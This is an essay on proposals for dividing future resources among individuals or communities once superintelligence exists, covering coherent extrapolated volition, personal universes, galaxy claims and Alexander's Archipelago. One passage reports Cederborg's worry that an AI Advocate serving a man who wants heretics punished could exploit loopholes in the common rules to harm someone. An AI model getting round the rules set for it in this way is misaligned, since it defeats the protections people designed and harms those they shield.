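# Persons or communities as holders of resource shares, and the guaranteed right to leave

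## Dividing resources instead of combining values

Several writers on advanced AI have proposed dividing the world's future resources (land, energy, matter and computing power) among different people or communities, who would each run their share by their own values. The proposals respond to the prospect of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Such a system could reshape almost everything, and because people disagree about how they would like things to be, someone has to decide whose wishes it should serve. The more familiar answer is *value aggregation*, which means combining many people's values into one plan or ranking that governs everything.

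People who will never agree on a common plan may still agree to divide resources. But a community that governs its own share will have members who suffer under its rules, and political philosophers have argued for decades about what a state owes such people. A common answer is a right to leave. A superintelligence might make that right far more effective than any state has, and the case for division depends largely on how much this would help those members.

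### One plan for everyone

The best-known design for value aggregation is coherent extrapolated volition. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should begin by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, reasoned better, were more like the people they hope to be, and had developed further together. In his starting example, a man wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says the man's *volition* is for box B, because he would have asked for it had he known. The AI would apply the same reasoning to much harder questions by modeling how people's wishes would develop with more knowledge and thought, and it would act where the results agree.

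Agreement here differs from a majority vote because a firm, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a mild, confused one among 60 per cent. In the version Yudkowsky sketched, the AI would need fairly little agreement to rule out a narrow range of disasters, and a great deal to steer humanity towards one particular future.

The proposal then depends on how far people would agree. Yudkowsky expected many conflicts to disappear, because they come from disputes over simple facts, bad reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. If conflicts remained, the AI was not to invent a consensus. If humanity turned out to want nothing coherent, the attempt should stop visibly and safely.

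*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives reasons to expect disagreement to grow. People with very different outlooks now agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but partly because these are useful for almost any aim. Once technology makes such goods abundant, the differences between people's ultimate aims will matter more. For example, a life designed to maximize pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which someone who values satisfying preferences could see as a loss. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together, whatever direction they took, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart.

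Neither side has direct evidence, since nobody has watched a person's values develop over a thousand years of reflection. The main question is whether reflection draws people toward the same values. Yudkowsky's hope requires this, while the walking comparison assumes the effect is weak or absent. Forethought's stronger argument is that broadly similar values are not precise enough to settle on a single plan for the universe. Even two people who arrived at classical utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total happiness, would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

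When most people agree, a minority may have reason to fear that agreement. Yudkowsky conceded that 80 per cent of humanity might form one coherent bloc and vote to disenfranchise the other 20. He declined to write a bill of rights into the design because, he argued, programmers who fix the outcome in advance have in effect taken over the world. His safeguard was a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome and switch the process off, but could not edit the outcome. A questioner objected that a minority might want power only over themselves. Yudkowsky replied that this already presupposed an arrangement built around individuals. Proposals to divide resources start from the questioner's position.

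### An equal part for each person

In 2010, in an online discussion of whether an AI could satisfy conflicting human values, Vladimir Nesov proposed a specific version of the idea. The universe would be divided into equal parts, one per person, and the AI would optimise each part for that person's preferences. Trade between the parts would then make each one also reflect what other people would like it to contain. Nesov offered this as a lower bound that any acceptable method of value aggregation ought at least to match. He thought it would be a great improvement on the present even if people's values had little in common.

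How good the floor is depends on what a person wants. Let *R* be all resources, *N* the number of people, and *u(r)* how well things go, by one person's own values, when she controls resources *r* and ignores what happens elsewhere. Before any trade she has *u(R/N)*, and with about eight billion people, *R/N* is one eight-billionth of the total. If she wants a long life, good company and a house by the sea, *u* levels off early, and *u(R/N)* may be almost as high as *u(R)*. If she wants as many happy beings as possible to exist, *u* rises in proportion to *r*, so she gets one eight-billionth of what she would get from controlling all resources.

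Trade lifts people above this floor when they value different things. Forethought imagines a majority with common-sense ideals and a smaller group that wants to maximize total wellbeing. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia, the smaller group takes every other reachable galaxy, and both come close to the best future they can conceive. People might also trade nearby resources for distant ones, or early use for later use. The gains shrink when both sides want as much as possible of everything for incompatible uses. Threats can turn the gains into losses. For example, someone who cares about animals might have to give up much of their share to a person who credibly threatens to mistreat animals.

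In reply to Nesov, one participant pointed out that an altruist might do badly if selfish people far outnumbered the altruists prepared to penalise selfishness. Nesov himself named another possible loser, someone who wants above all to see others punished and is worse off when they flourish. He doubted that any human being is like that, since he expected people's values to differ only within a common human range. If he is wrong, the floor does not hold for everyone, though a scheme that disappoints vindictive people has not obviously failed.

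Another participant objected that resources would be difficult to divide among individuals, because they expected most people in the future to be elements of bigger people, minds that contain what would now count as separate persons. Someone answered that in existing societies, serving each member's preferences can already help to serve the society's. A further reply was to divide the resources once and for all among the people alive now, according to what each would want on reflection. That works as long as individuals remain reasonably distinct until the AI arrives, but it makes everybody born later, and every mind that people later build or merge into, dependent on what the original owners choose to give.

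Yudkowsky had already rejected individual division as a starting point, although he thought it might make sense as an eventual outcome. He called it a "one-way hatch" because a collective process can decide to give everyone a separate domain, but people in separate domains cannot then rewrite the rules that created those domains. Any mistake about who counts as an individual would therefore become permanent. He gave the example of a six-month-old, whose mind contains no intention of becoming an adult. An AI that served the infant's literal wishes might turn the child into something its parents would mourn. The objection is strongest against a division that nobody can amend. A scheme could let people revise its rules by a very large majority, but that would reintroduce some aggregation of values.

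Dividing resources doesn't entirely remove the need to combine values. Yudkowsky's example of a rule that a callous majority might adopt lets anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent beings and torturing them. An equal division without common rules would permit the same thing. People therefore have to decide together how to measure equal shares, what nobody may do even with their own share, and which offers count as threats. Division still has an advantage, because this list is much shorter than a plan for the whole universe.

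### The believer and her neighbour

Nesov gave each share of the resources to one person, but many of the things people want require others to take part. For example, a believer might want her whole town to keep the Sabbath, with the shops shut, while her neighbour wants to open his workshop that day.

If persons control the resources, she can keep the Sabbath on her part and he can work on his. He loses nothing, but she has a day of rest without a town that rests with her. She may find others who share her wish and combine her part with theirs. If she only wants quiet and the neighbour does not much mind, she may also pay him to keep his shutters down. But if she wants the people of this town to keep the day because it is holy, she cannot get that by paying them.

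If the town controls the resources, the believer benefits instead of her neighbour. A majority votes for a Sabbath law, which gives her the life she wanted but means he must close the workshop or break the law. Suppose a thousand people live there and nine hundred of them are observant. An equal division among persons would have left the other hundred with a tenth of the town's resources, whereas a division among communities lets the nine hundred make rules for all of it. Neither division is neutral between the believer and her neighbour.

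A *share* is a part of all available resources, and its *holder* is the person or community with the right to decide, within common rules, how to use it. A *community* is a self-governing group whose rules bind its members while they belong to it. An *internal minority* consists of members whom those rules disadvantage, or whom the others outvote in making them. The neighbour belongs to an internal minority. The women of a community in which only men make the rules may also belong to one, even if they are more than half of its members.

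The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the classic description of a world of such communities in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people differ, so no single society is best for all of them. Even if one ideal pattern existed, he thought it very unlikely that anyone could plan it, in a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023). People should instead be free to found, join and leave communities of every kind, under a minimal state that protects their rights and imposes no ideal of its own. A community may then be much stricter than the state. Friedman's *Utopia In ASU*, a defence of the book, gives Nozick's two reasons for this, which are that people who live face to face cannot avoid what offends them and that a community may own its land jointly. Nozick left open whether the voters of a small village could ban offensive conduct from the public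 streets, a question close to the Sabbath case. Bader's *The framework for utopia* identifies a weakness in the argument, which is that members' decision to stay shows they think their community the best available only if they can move without expense or other burden and nobody coerces them. Nozick's idea still appears in writing on AI. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* mentions it as a possible model, alongside Scott Alexander's Archipelago, an essay that imagines an island for each community.

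In Nozick's world, the neighbour's protection is that he can leave town, but a right to leave can mean different things. A *formal right of exit* means that nobody may forcibly stop him from leaving. A *realistic right of exit*, the political philosopher Susan Okin's term, is one that he has the knowledge, means and upbringing to use. A man who has never heard of other towns, or who learnt as a child that outsiders are damned, may have the formal right without the realistic one. A *guaranteed exit* is a right to leave that an outside power, the *guarantor*, enforces against the community, while also providing the person with transport, means and a destination. The guarantor might be a common government or a superintelligence. Even a guaranteed exit can fall short of a realistic one, because transport is of little use to someone who cannot imagine leaving.

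### What a designer has to decide

The choice between persons and communities as holders comes first because it affects all the later decisions. If persons hold the shares, a community is a pool of its members' shares, and a member who leaves can in principle withdraw her own. If communities hold them, members have only the claims the scheme grants them, and the limits on a community's power matter much more. The common rules might forbid only killing and imprisonment, or they might also regulate marriage, schooling and religious discipline.

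The neighbour's *exit cost* is everything he loses by leaving, including his workshop and his family ties. A designer can reduce the material losses with a *portable share*, a part of the resources that he takes with him. This leaves less for the people who stay, and they may have arranged their lives around what he takes. Children need separate treatment because they did not choose their community and because the adults who raise them influence whether they will ever want to leave.

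Finally, someone has to enforce the right to leave against communities that would rather keep their members. A guarantor strong enough to do this in every community could also use its power for other purposes, so the designer must decide who controls it, how much it may observe of life inside a community, and when it may intervene.

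## A share for each person

A scheme that gives resource shares to individuals must specify what each person receives, who builds a world from their wishes, and which rules they must follow. Nesov's equal division of the universe left most of this open. Three later proposals fill in the details, but they differ so much that an objection to one may not apply to another.

### Universes, utopias and galaxies

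The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, proposes giving everyone a simulated world. He divides the problem of aligning AI with humanity into learning what each person values, merging the results, and building a system that acts on them. He assumes that someone will solve the first and last parts. He thinks merging is probably impossible without sacrificing somebody's interests, so he drops it. Instead, a superintelligent AI would run a separate universe for each person and keep adjusting it to what she would want on reflection. She could enter it as a software copy of her mind, or robots could look after her body while she experienced the simulation through her senses. Another superintelligence would run the physical world outside and allocate resources among the universes. Other people would live elsewhere, safe from her, and her universe would have hardly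 any rules. She could be a king or a slave in it, and it need not be fair or free of pain.

*The ELYSIUM Proposal*, by the online writer Roko (2024), also gives each person a separate world, and an AI "Advocate" that builds it around what the person would want on reflection, but it adds common rules. Nobody may torture an unwilling victim, however much the torturer enjoys it, or use a utopia as a weapon. An Advocate may create new minds only if they enthusiastically consent to existing. Roko leaves the other rules open and suggests that people might negotiate them, with help from AI, when they set up the scheme.

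The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a July 2026 scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. In the epilogue, delegates negotiate a treaty on space, and everyone receives a tradable claim worth, on average, about a ten-billionth of everything humanity can reach. Owners decide what happens in their galaxies, and may sell them for assets on Earth or buy more. Nobody may practise slavery or torture. An AI on every probe might enforce property rights, an idea that Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept this material out of the main text because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find galaxy auctions too strange. The AI Futures Project recommends the plan but does not predict that it will happen.

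### The case for persons

Under any of these designs, the neighbour from the Sabbath town can open his workshop without winning a vote. The designer also avoids awkward decisions, such as which groups count as communities, who belongs to them and who may speak for them. A woman who is a believer, a trade unionist and a member of a linguistic minority does not have to choose which of those communities will hold her share.

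Roko adds that most human conflicts arise from proximity. People who live far from everyone else need little policing, and hardly anyone starts a vendetta against a stranger on another continent. If that pattern continues, giving people separate places will prevent most quarrels, leaving fewer for rules to settle. But the evidence comes from people who could not easily reach each other, and an owner with a superintelligent assistant can reach people far away.

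Another argument for individual shares is that persons can suffer and cultures cannot. If a language dies out because all its speakers came to prefer another, it is hard to name anyone who was wronged. If some speakers wanted to keep it and could not, they have lost something, but their loss already counts in a scheme based on persons. A defender of communities can accept this and still point out that none of these speakers could have preserved the language alone. The case for individual holding therefore depends on whether people with separate shares can create things like a language together.

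They can try by *pooling*, in which several holders agree to run their shares as one. In the town of a thousand, the nine hundred observant people could merge their shares into a district where the shops close on the Sabbath. The district would have rules, officials and disputes like any other community, but everybody in it would have agreed to join.

Their agreement has to specify how long it lasts. If members may withdraw whenever they like, the district cannot count on keeping the land under its prayer house, and a member whose plot lies in the middle can demand favours for staying. If the agreement lasts for ever, the nine hundred have created a community that holds its own share, and the first of them to lose her faith is in the position her neighbour would have been in under a Sabbath law. Yampolskiy chooses withdrawal. He allows two or more people to live in one universe if they can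 agree on values that satisfy them all. But each then gets a world that fits her less well, so he wants them to have a "divorce" option. Divorce is relatively easy in a simulation because the AI can copy the scenery for both sides, which nobody can do with land.

### Goods that need other people

A believer who wants to live in a town that keeps the Sabbath could have one in a universe of her own. Yampolskiy suggests that the other inhabitants of such a universe could be characters with no consciousness, but then she would be the only one in town who keeps the day because it is holy. He also thinks it probably desirable that users forget they are in a simulation. Forgetting would spare her the disappointment, but it would not give her the fellow believers she wanted. If the AI instead made the townspeople conscious, it would create new persons with interests of their own, which is a difficulty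 for any division of resources.

Yampolskiy's main claim is that personal universes are strictly better for every possible agent except those who want other people's worlds to suit those people less well. This exception is too narrow. The believer wishes nobody ill, but she wants real people to share a practice with her. If they all move to universes of their own, she loses them and may be worse off.

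How much pooling shares can help a person depends on whom she needs. A chess player can find opponents among billions of people, but a grandmother who wants her own grandchildren to speak her language cannot replace them with willing strangers. When individuals hold the shares, both can look for partners, but neither has any claim on a person who declines. That seems right when a believer's neighbour, who never shared her faith, declines to join her. It is harder to accept when no pool will admit someone, because she may own a galaxy and have nobody to live there with.

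Pools can also fail among people who all want them. Suppose each of *n* people can spend her share on something only she values, worth 1 to her per unit, or on a common project worth *v* per unit to every one of them, whoever contributes. If they all contribute, each receives *nv* for every unit she gives up, so they all gain when *nv* is greater than 1. But her own unit brings her only *v*, so if *v* is less than 1, she does better by keeping her share and benefiting from what the others contribute. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of a million galaxy owners who value a common project a thousandth as much as their private ones. Here *nv* is 1,000, so full cooperation would make the outcome a thousand times better by each owner's own standards, but each would still prefer to let the others contribute and keep her own share.

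A Sabbath district largely avoids this trap because its members can refuse entry to anyone who has not contributed. The trap is worst for projects that people value simply because they exist, since an owner who pays nothing gets the same satisfaction as one who pays.

Contracts are only a limited remedy for free-riding. If a contract takes effect only once everybody has signed, the last person to sign can demand extra payment. If it needs fewer signatures, each person can decline to sign and hope that enough others will. Forethought at first expected superintelligence to solve the problem by making bargains easy to strike and promises credible, but came to think that free-riding is surprisingly hard to prevent. An owner might even alter her own mind so that she no longer cares about the project and has no reason to pay for it. Forethought's more reliable remedy is a government that taxes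 everyone to fund what they vote for. Persons would still hold the shares, but the majority would decide how much of them to take in tax.

### Owners who care how others live

Separate places do not help much if people have strong wishes about each other's lives. In the discussion of ELYSIUM, Thomas Cederborg imagines a man called Bob, who does not want to hurt anyone but believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics. Bob's Advocate is then a very capable AI with a reason to harm Steve, a heretic whose only protection is a list of rules. Cederborg argues that even if the rules were perfectly enforced, the Advocate could make a mind resembling Steve that consents to exist and then suffers without anyone torturing it. The designers could close this loophole, but he expects an AI cleverer than the people who wrote the rules to find others. He would prefer to give each person influence over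 which wishes about her any AI adopts.

Roko replied that the AIs that enforce the rules need not be weaker than the Advocates, and proposed a "cosmic block" that would keep Bob's Advocate from knowing that Steve exists. For the block to work, Bob might also have to forget Steve, which would be a large demand because the two used to live in the same town.

Another of Roko's suggestions would let anyone stop an activity by giving up as many resources as the other person spends on it. Both amounts would then be destroyed. Since both sides lose, they have good reason to negotiate. Cederborg objects that this does not deter people who need very little. If everyone has an equal share, ten people who want only a long life could wipe out nine people they dislike by giving up nine of their ten shares. They would have a tenth of a share each, which is still more than they can use. In the same way,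 a majority of 55 per cent could destroy everything the other 45 per cent own and live comfortably on what remained, even though 90 per cent of all resources would be gone.

People with modest wants have an advantage because they can credibly threaten to use up almost everything they have. In the terms used earlier, their *u(r)* levels off early, so they would lose little by doing so. Someone who wants as much as possible of something loses with every unit she gives up. Equal shares therefore do not give people equal power over each other if they can use their shares to interfere. Roko conceded that there was no fully satisfactory answer yet, but thought that most conflicts could become bargaining over who gets how much and that the rest "could get messy".

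### People who arrive later

An equal division gives equal shares only to the people who exist when it happens, and they may know very little about what they are dividing. *Carving up the future* notes that Spain and Portugal agreed on a line splitting the Americas between them only 15 months after Columbus returned in March 1493. They had no maps, and Columbus believed he had reached Asia. The people already living in the Americas had no part in the treaty. In a division of the universe, most of the people left out would not exist yet.

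The supplement on space governance that accompanies AI 2040 considers releasing resources in stages, with a tenth released immediately, another after a century, another after a millennium and so on. This leaves something for people born later, but nobody can know in advance whether it will be a fair amount. If today's eight billion people took the first tenth and left the rest, shares would be equal only if exactly 72 billion more people were born. If a trillion were born, each would get less than a tenth of what each person alive today got.

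The holders can influence that number. If every new person receives a share from a common reserve, whoever can create people fastest gains the most, provided the new people share her aims. Yampolskiy welcomes the possibility of copying a person at several points in her life and giving each copy its own universe. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of such universes. One trillion universes would be 125 for each person alive today. If everyone were copied repeatedly, then after seven doublings there would be 128 of each person, too many for one trillion universes.

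A scheme could count all copies of a person as one holder, but that does not help with children, or with new minds that resemble their makers without being copies. Another solution is to require people to give part of their own share to anyone they bring into existence. This protects the reserve from people who reproduce quickly, and ensures that everyone starts with something. But a couple who divide everything they own among eight children leave each child a quarter of what each parent had, while an only child gets twice a parent's share. Within a few generations, an equal division would become very unequal because of decisions that the poorer heirs did not make.

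### Sale and permanent wealth

People can also lose equal shares by selling them. In July 2026, a critic of AI 2040's epilogue objected on the forum LessWrong that free sale would let people who happened to be rich when superintelligence arrived buy permanent ownership of space. The critic argued that this inequality would matter far more than a difference in luxury. A second mansion adds little to a life, but the energy in a second galaxy could keep a mind running about twice as long, so someone with one galaxy would die roughly a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand. The critic compared the scheme to the privatisation of Russian industry after 1991, when ordinary citizens received vouchers for state companies, sold them cheaply, and saw control pass to a few people within a decade.

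A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement expected the opposite, because if everyone on Earth suddenly owns a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, there may not be enough money to persuade more than a small minority to sell, even if most owners care only a little about their galaxies. A rough calculation illustrates both views. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, and all the world's assets were worth about $500 trillion in early 2026. If buyers spent all of that on galaxies, they could pay $25,000 for each. Many owners might refuse so little, but a billionaire could buy 40,000 galaxies at that price from those who accept, so even a small minority of sellers would be enough to create very large estates.

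How many people accept depends on how badly they need money. Russians sold their vouchers during an economic collapse. In AI 2040, everyone receives a yearly dividend that, according to *Introducing Plan A*, reaches $1.6 million by 2035, so a wave of desperate selling is much less likely than the Russian comparison suggests. People may still sell because they are careless or do not expect others to respect their claims. *Dos Capital* questions whether property rights would last at the scale of galaxies, and warns that if AIs may own capital, they will end up with all of it because they will earn the best returns. Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises the happier possibility that well-aligned superintelligences might level out old inequalities, in which case they, rather than the owners, would decide who holds what.

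The critic proposes making shares inalienable, so that holders could not sell them, use them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years. Most countries already ban the sale of organs, and Americans cannot sign away their future Social Security benefits. But a strict ban would also rule out much of the trade that makes people better off than an equal division alone would. It would limit pooling too, because someone who cannot transfer her share can only lend it to a community and must be able to take it back. Believers who want to build a district that will outlast them would have to persuade every new generation of holders to renew the loan, which may be an advantage for anyone who worries about communities that trap their members.

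None of the authors answered this critic in the discussion under the announcement, but one said there that the epilogue tried to sketch in concrete detail what a solution might look like, and that in practice people should mostly hand such questions over to AIs. The supplement had considered making people wait before they could sell, but described even this as somewhat paternalistic. The epilogue also includes a plan to give a tenth of resources to people who had behaved altruistically. The critic doubted that this would work, because people who fear permanent inequality will try to get rich first, and because a reward for altruism is easy to game.

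### Signs of failure

An early sign that individual holding is failing would be a growing number of people living entirely on other people's resources. Unequal holdings need not be alarming if everyone keeps enough to live independently. But an owner who has bought a million people's galaxies and lets them stay in effect governs them, and they have no vote. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement noted that the epilogue forbids slavery and torture but does not specify whether people have a right to leave. That omission could matter more to a tenant with no share of her own than the rule against torture.

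The terms on which people pool their shares also matter. If many owners want the same project and it never starts, they are probably waiting for each other, and some form of taxation may be necessary. The opposite failure is a pool that accepts only permanent pledges. Another participant in the same discussion feared that believers would tell their AIs to keep them faithful forever, and that others would copy them to prove their own devotion. Each such pledge would be voluntary when made. But after enough of them, the official register would still list millions of separate holders, though hardly any could use their shares against their group's wishes.

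## A share for each community

If individual owners are likely to pool their resources in groups that are hard to leave, a designer might as well give the shares to groups from the start and decide openly what the groups may do. Scott Alexander, the blogger who later helped write AI 2040, described a world of this kind in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). The essay imagines a wizard, many empty islands and a small common government, with no superintelligence and hardly any economics.

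### Donuts and billboards

Alexander begins with the liberal rule that people may do as they please if they harm nobody else. He sees a problem with this rule because people choose differently in different surroundings. A tobacco billboard doesn't injure or rob anyone, but if more people get cancer where it hangs, saying that they chose to smoke is not much of an answer. Similarly, when he was on a diet, colleagues kept leaving open boxes of donuts in the doctors' lounge, and he knew he would take one, two or three. He did not think they were doing anything wrong, or that anyone should ban donuts, but his freedom to refuse did not solve his problem. If he had asked them to stop, they probably would have carried on, and he would have met another open box elsewhere anyway.

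Complaints like this come from both left and right. People who used to tell conservatives to switch off programmes that offended them now object to media that demean women. Alexander does not see how a society could refuse to restrict such media if research proved that they lead to more rape. That society would also have to listen to conservatives who believe that close religious communities make people more generous and less violent. He thinks there is plenty of evidence for this belief, but his argument requires only that it could be true. The believer who wants her town to keep the Sabbath is in much the same position as the dieter, because both need other people to refrain from something.

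One response is to let the government regulate indirect harms. Alexander distinguishes a strict harm principle, which lets the state act only against violence and theft, from a loose one, which also lets it act against whatever weakens society's moral fabric. Hardly anyone wants to live by the strict principle alone, but the loose one gives everyone a reason to control everyone else. For example, opponents of gay marriage say it will spread disease, and opponents of religious schools say the pupils will grow up to commit hate crimes. Such arguments almost never end in agreement, so the stronger group gets its way. Freedom of religion worked better because Catholics and Protestants could live together without first agreeing on who was right.

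His solution is to let people who want the same surroundings live together in them. In effect, he applies something close to the strict principle between communities, but lets each community be as loose as it likes within its borders.

### The wizard's islands

In the essay, a wizard reveals an archipelago that geographers had missed. He offers directions and a free galleon to anyone who can gather enough like-minded people for a self-sustaining colony. Some conservatives start a community that bans sexual deviancy and shows only wholesome films. Followers of the novelist Ayn Rand start one with no regulation of business, and some people who badly want to lose weight start one where nobody may leave donuts out in the doctors' lounge. Most communities have a charter that states their ideals and sets up a government, which may be anything from an absolute monarchy to a direct democracy. They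 ask that only people who agree with those ideals enter.

The wizard then brings the communities together under a common government called UniGov. Communities may not make war on each other, and each contributes to a military that stops invaders and enforces a rule about spillovers. For example, if one community's carbon emissions threaten to destroy others, UniGov orders it to stop and sends in troops if it refuses. Nobody may broadcast material at a community that does not want it, or bring televisions to people who have chosen to live without modern technology. Each community decides how much information it exchanges with the rest of the world.

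UniGov also guarantees everyone the right to leave their community. Alexander imagines conservative Christians whose daughter is an atheist and a lesbian. She can walk into a UniGov embassy, ask for a free ticket, and be on an island of lesbian separatists the next day. If anyone blocks her way, threatens her family or puts the slightest pressure on her to stay, "UniGov burns their city and salts their field." Taken literally, this penalty would do the most harm to the people still living there, including any who also hoped to leave.

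Other communities may turn immigrants away, so UniGov runs a deliberately bland capital that admits anyone, which gives everyone with a ticket somewhere to go. People who dislike every existing community can gather supporters and ask for a galleon to uninhabited land. UniGov also teaches every child about the other communities and taxes some of those who leave.

Alexander thinks the right to leave will also help people who stay. If a factory owner's workers can all move to a nearby cooperative at public expense, the owner will probably let them form a union. Alexander also points to people who escaped oppression by moving, such as the Jews who went from Eastern Europe to America and the black families who left the American South. The factory argument works only while the owner needs workers. In a community where machines do all the work, the rulers might be glad to see discontented people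 go, unless the community's income depends on how many people live there.

Libertarians can like this world because UniGov does little, and conservatives because it lets them build cohesive towns. Alexander considers it a liberal utopia, perhaps even a leftist one, because it treats whole ways of life the way liberalism treats private opinions.

In an earlier version of the essay, Alexander explained that the idea came from an online role-playing game he had started about three years before. About two dozen players founded small states, among them liberal democracies, monastic orders, a tribe of violent cannibals and a copy of Plato's Republic in an underground cave. Alexander gave himself absolute power, and the players had an elected figurehead. After about a year, several important players left, others disliked how much he had shaped the backstory, and the game gradually ended. Nobody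 in it had a home or a family to lose, so it is poor evidence of how real communities would behave. In the game's original plot, the wizard's role belonged to the absolute ruler of the last surviving city, who let people with other ideas leave to settle the world and promised to protect them.

### Dividing a thousand units

Alexander hardly needs a rule for dividing land, because his archipelago always has another empty island. A scheme that divides all resources needs such a rule because nothing is left over. Suppose the people of the Sabbath town separate into two communities, one of the nine hundred observant people and one of the other hundred, with 1,000 units of resources to divide.

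The simplest rule gives each community an equal share. Both then get 500 units, which is 0.56 for each observant person and 5 for each of the others. The observant can get more by splitting into nine communities of a hundred, which makes ten communities with 100 units each and gives everyone 1 unit. But if the others then split into ten communities of ten people each, they again get more per person than the observant.

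| Rule and response | Communities | Units per observant person | Units per other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, nobody splits | 2 | 0.56 | 5 |
| Equal shares, the 900 split into nine | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal shares, the 100 then split into ten | 19 | 0.53 | 5.26 |
| Shares per head | any number | 1 | 1 |

If nothing stops this race, it ends with a thousand communities of one person each, which is Nesov's equal division among individuals. A minimum size would stop it earlier. With a minimum of fifty, there would be eighteen observant communities and two others, and everyone would again have 1 unit. But people could then live in a larger community only by accepting a smaller share each. If two of the twenty merged, their members' combined share would fall from 100 units to about 53. The observant wanted one town, so they might keep it and register eighteen charters, and an official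 would have to decide which of these represented real communities.

Nigeria had three regions in 1960, twelve states by 1970, nineteen by 1976 and thirty-six by October 1996, according to the Forum of Federations' *Federal Republic of Nigeria*. A commentator in the Nigerian newspaper Leadership argues that politicians keep demanding new states mainly because states are entitled to 26.72 per cent of the monthly revenue in the federal account. Money cannot be the only reason, since the first large increase came in May 1967, on the eve of a civil war. The revenue share still gives local leaders a reason to want their own state, even if they would govern it badly.

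If shares are set per head, a community gains nothing by splitting. The larger community gets 900 units and the smaller one 100, and however either divides itself, its members together receive the same amount. Economists have studied this as the bankruptcy problem, in which creditors claim more than an estate contains. Here a community's claim would be its number of members. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) credits O'Neill with a 1982 proof that only proportional division meets these conditions: merging or splitting claims never changes the total that the claimants involved receive, equal claims get equal awards, small changes in claims don't cause jumps in awards, the whole estate goes to the claimants, and someone with a claim of zero doesn't affect anyone else.

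Compromises between equal and proportional shares tend to reintroduce the problem. One well-known rule gives all creditors the same amount, except that nobody receives more than her claim. If two creditors claim 2 each from an estate of 2, they get 1 each. If one of them splits into two creditors who claim 1 each, each of the three gets two-thirds, so the splitter gains a third. *Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (2026) uses these claims to show that creditors can gain by splitting under this rule, and by merging under the opposite rule, which makes everyone bear an equal loss as far as possible. The equal-loss rule can also leave a small community with nothing. If every person in the two communities claimed 2 units, the larger community would claim 1,800 and the smaller one 200, which is 1,000 more than there is. The smaller one would lose its entire claim, and the larger one would take all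 1,000 units.

O'Neill's result concerns ways of regrouping a fixed total of claims, but communities can also create new claims by having children or building new minds. Suppose the smaller community doubles to two hundred while the larger stays the same size. There are now 1,100 people, so the smaller community's share rises from 100 units to 182, and the larger one's falls from 900 to 818. After four doublings, the smaller community has 1,600 members and controls 64 per cent of the resources. Each person, including those in the growing community, then has only 0.4 units. That might deter a family, but it might not deter rulers who care about the community's total power. Those rulers can use the community's schools, taxes and pulpits to encourage births.

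A designer could prevent this by counting everyone once and fixing each community's share from then on. A community that grew would then have fewer resources per member, without reducing any other community's share. It would also have a reason to refuse converts, since the same share would have to support more people, unless converts could bring resources from the communities they had left.

### Who counts and who speaks

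Before anyone can count a community's members, someone has to decide which groups are communities. Alexander gave two answers. In the game, any tribe with "a coherent philosophy" could apply, stating where it wanted to live and with how much technology and magic. Someone had to judge coherence, and presumably reject philosophies that failed. In the final essay, founders only have to assemble enough willing people. This leaves an official much less to decide, because checking a list of signatures is easier than judging whether a philosophy is coherent.

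Signatures work well for new colonies but less well for existing groups, because a nation, a church and a town may all claim the same woman as a member. A register in which each adult signs for one community would stop them counting her three times, though she would have to choose which of the three should control her share. People who refused to sign for any community could count towards the capital, so that nobody would lose a share by declining to join.

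It is harder to say who speaks for a community whose members disagree. Suppose five hundred of the observant come to want a stricter Sabbath and the other four hundred prefer the old one. Each side claims to be the true community and wants the prayer house. If they separated, shares per head would give the stricter group 500 units and the others 400, but somebody would still have to decide whether they may separate and who keeps the building. If any group can secede with its units whenever it likes, the community holds its share only while its members agree, which is close to individual holding with voluntary pools. If nobody can secede without the majority's consent, the four hundred are in the same position that made their old neighbours want a community of their own.

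The person who speaks for a community may also give away what it owns. When individuals hold the shares, a careless seller loses only her own, but a monarch whose charter allows it could sell 900 units, and his subjects would have no claim on the buyer. The common rules could sensibly require a vote before any sale that a community cannot reverse, but then no community could be as absolute a monarchy as Alexander permits.

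### An attack on Archipelago

In *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex* (Alexander's blog), a reader on the forum LessWrong criticized the essay at length. The critic's first complaint was that a utopia has to apply to our world, and that this one does not because it relies on a wizard with empty islands. The critic argued that if dogs were seven feet tall, it would make sense to require training for all of them, but that this is no reason to require it for the dogs we have. One commenter replied that every model leaves things out, and that a good one helps people notice what matters. Another thought Alexander wanted a standard for judging real changes, such as California or Texas leaving the United States.

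The essay supports the second reply. Alexander admits there is no vast frontier, and his practical suggestions are modest. For example, he thinks a conservative Christian law school in Canada should be free to keep its rules about sex, and that people should form more subcultures, especially online. The complaint is also weaker against plans for a world with superintelligence, because space would supply the frontier and an AI could do the wizard's work, though people would still have to trust it.

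The critic also predicts two opposite failures. If anyone can leave and found an island, every quarrel will drive somebody away, until communities consist of one or two people. But islands have to support themselves, so they must be large, and people will put up with oppression to get the goods they need. Which failure is more likely depends on how hard it is to live in a small group. Trade would make it easier, and Alexander seems to allow trade, since he forbids importing televisions only where people do not want them. Very cheap automated production would make it much easier still, so in the world that the AI proposals describe, the greater danger is that communities break up. However, Alexander doubts that many people would move, given their ties to friends, family and work. If communities did shrink to single persons, the main losers would be people like the believer, who needed the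 others to stay.

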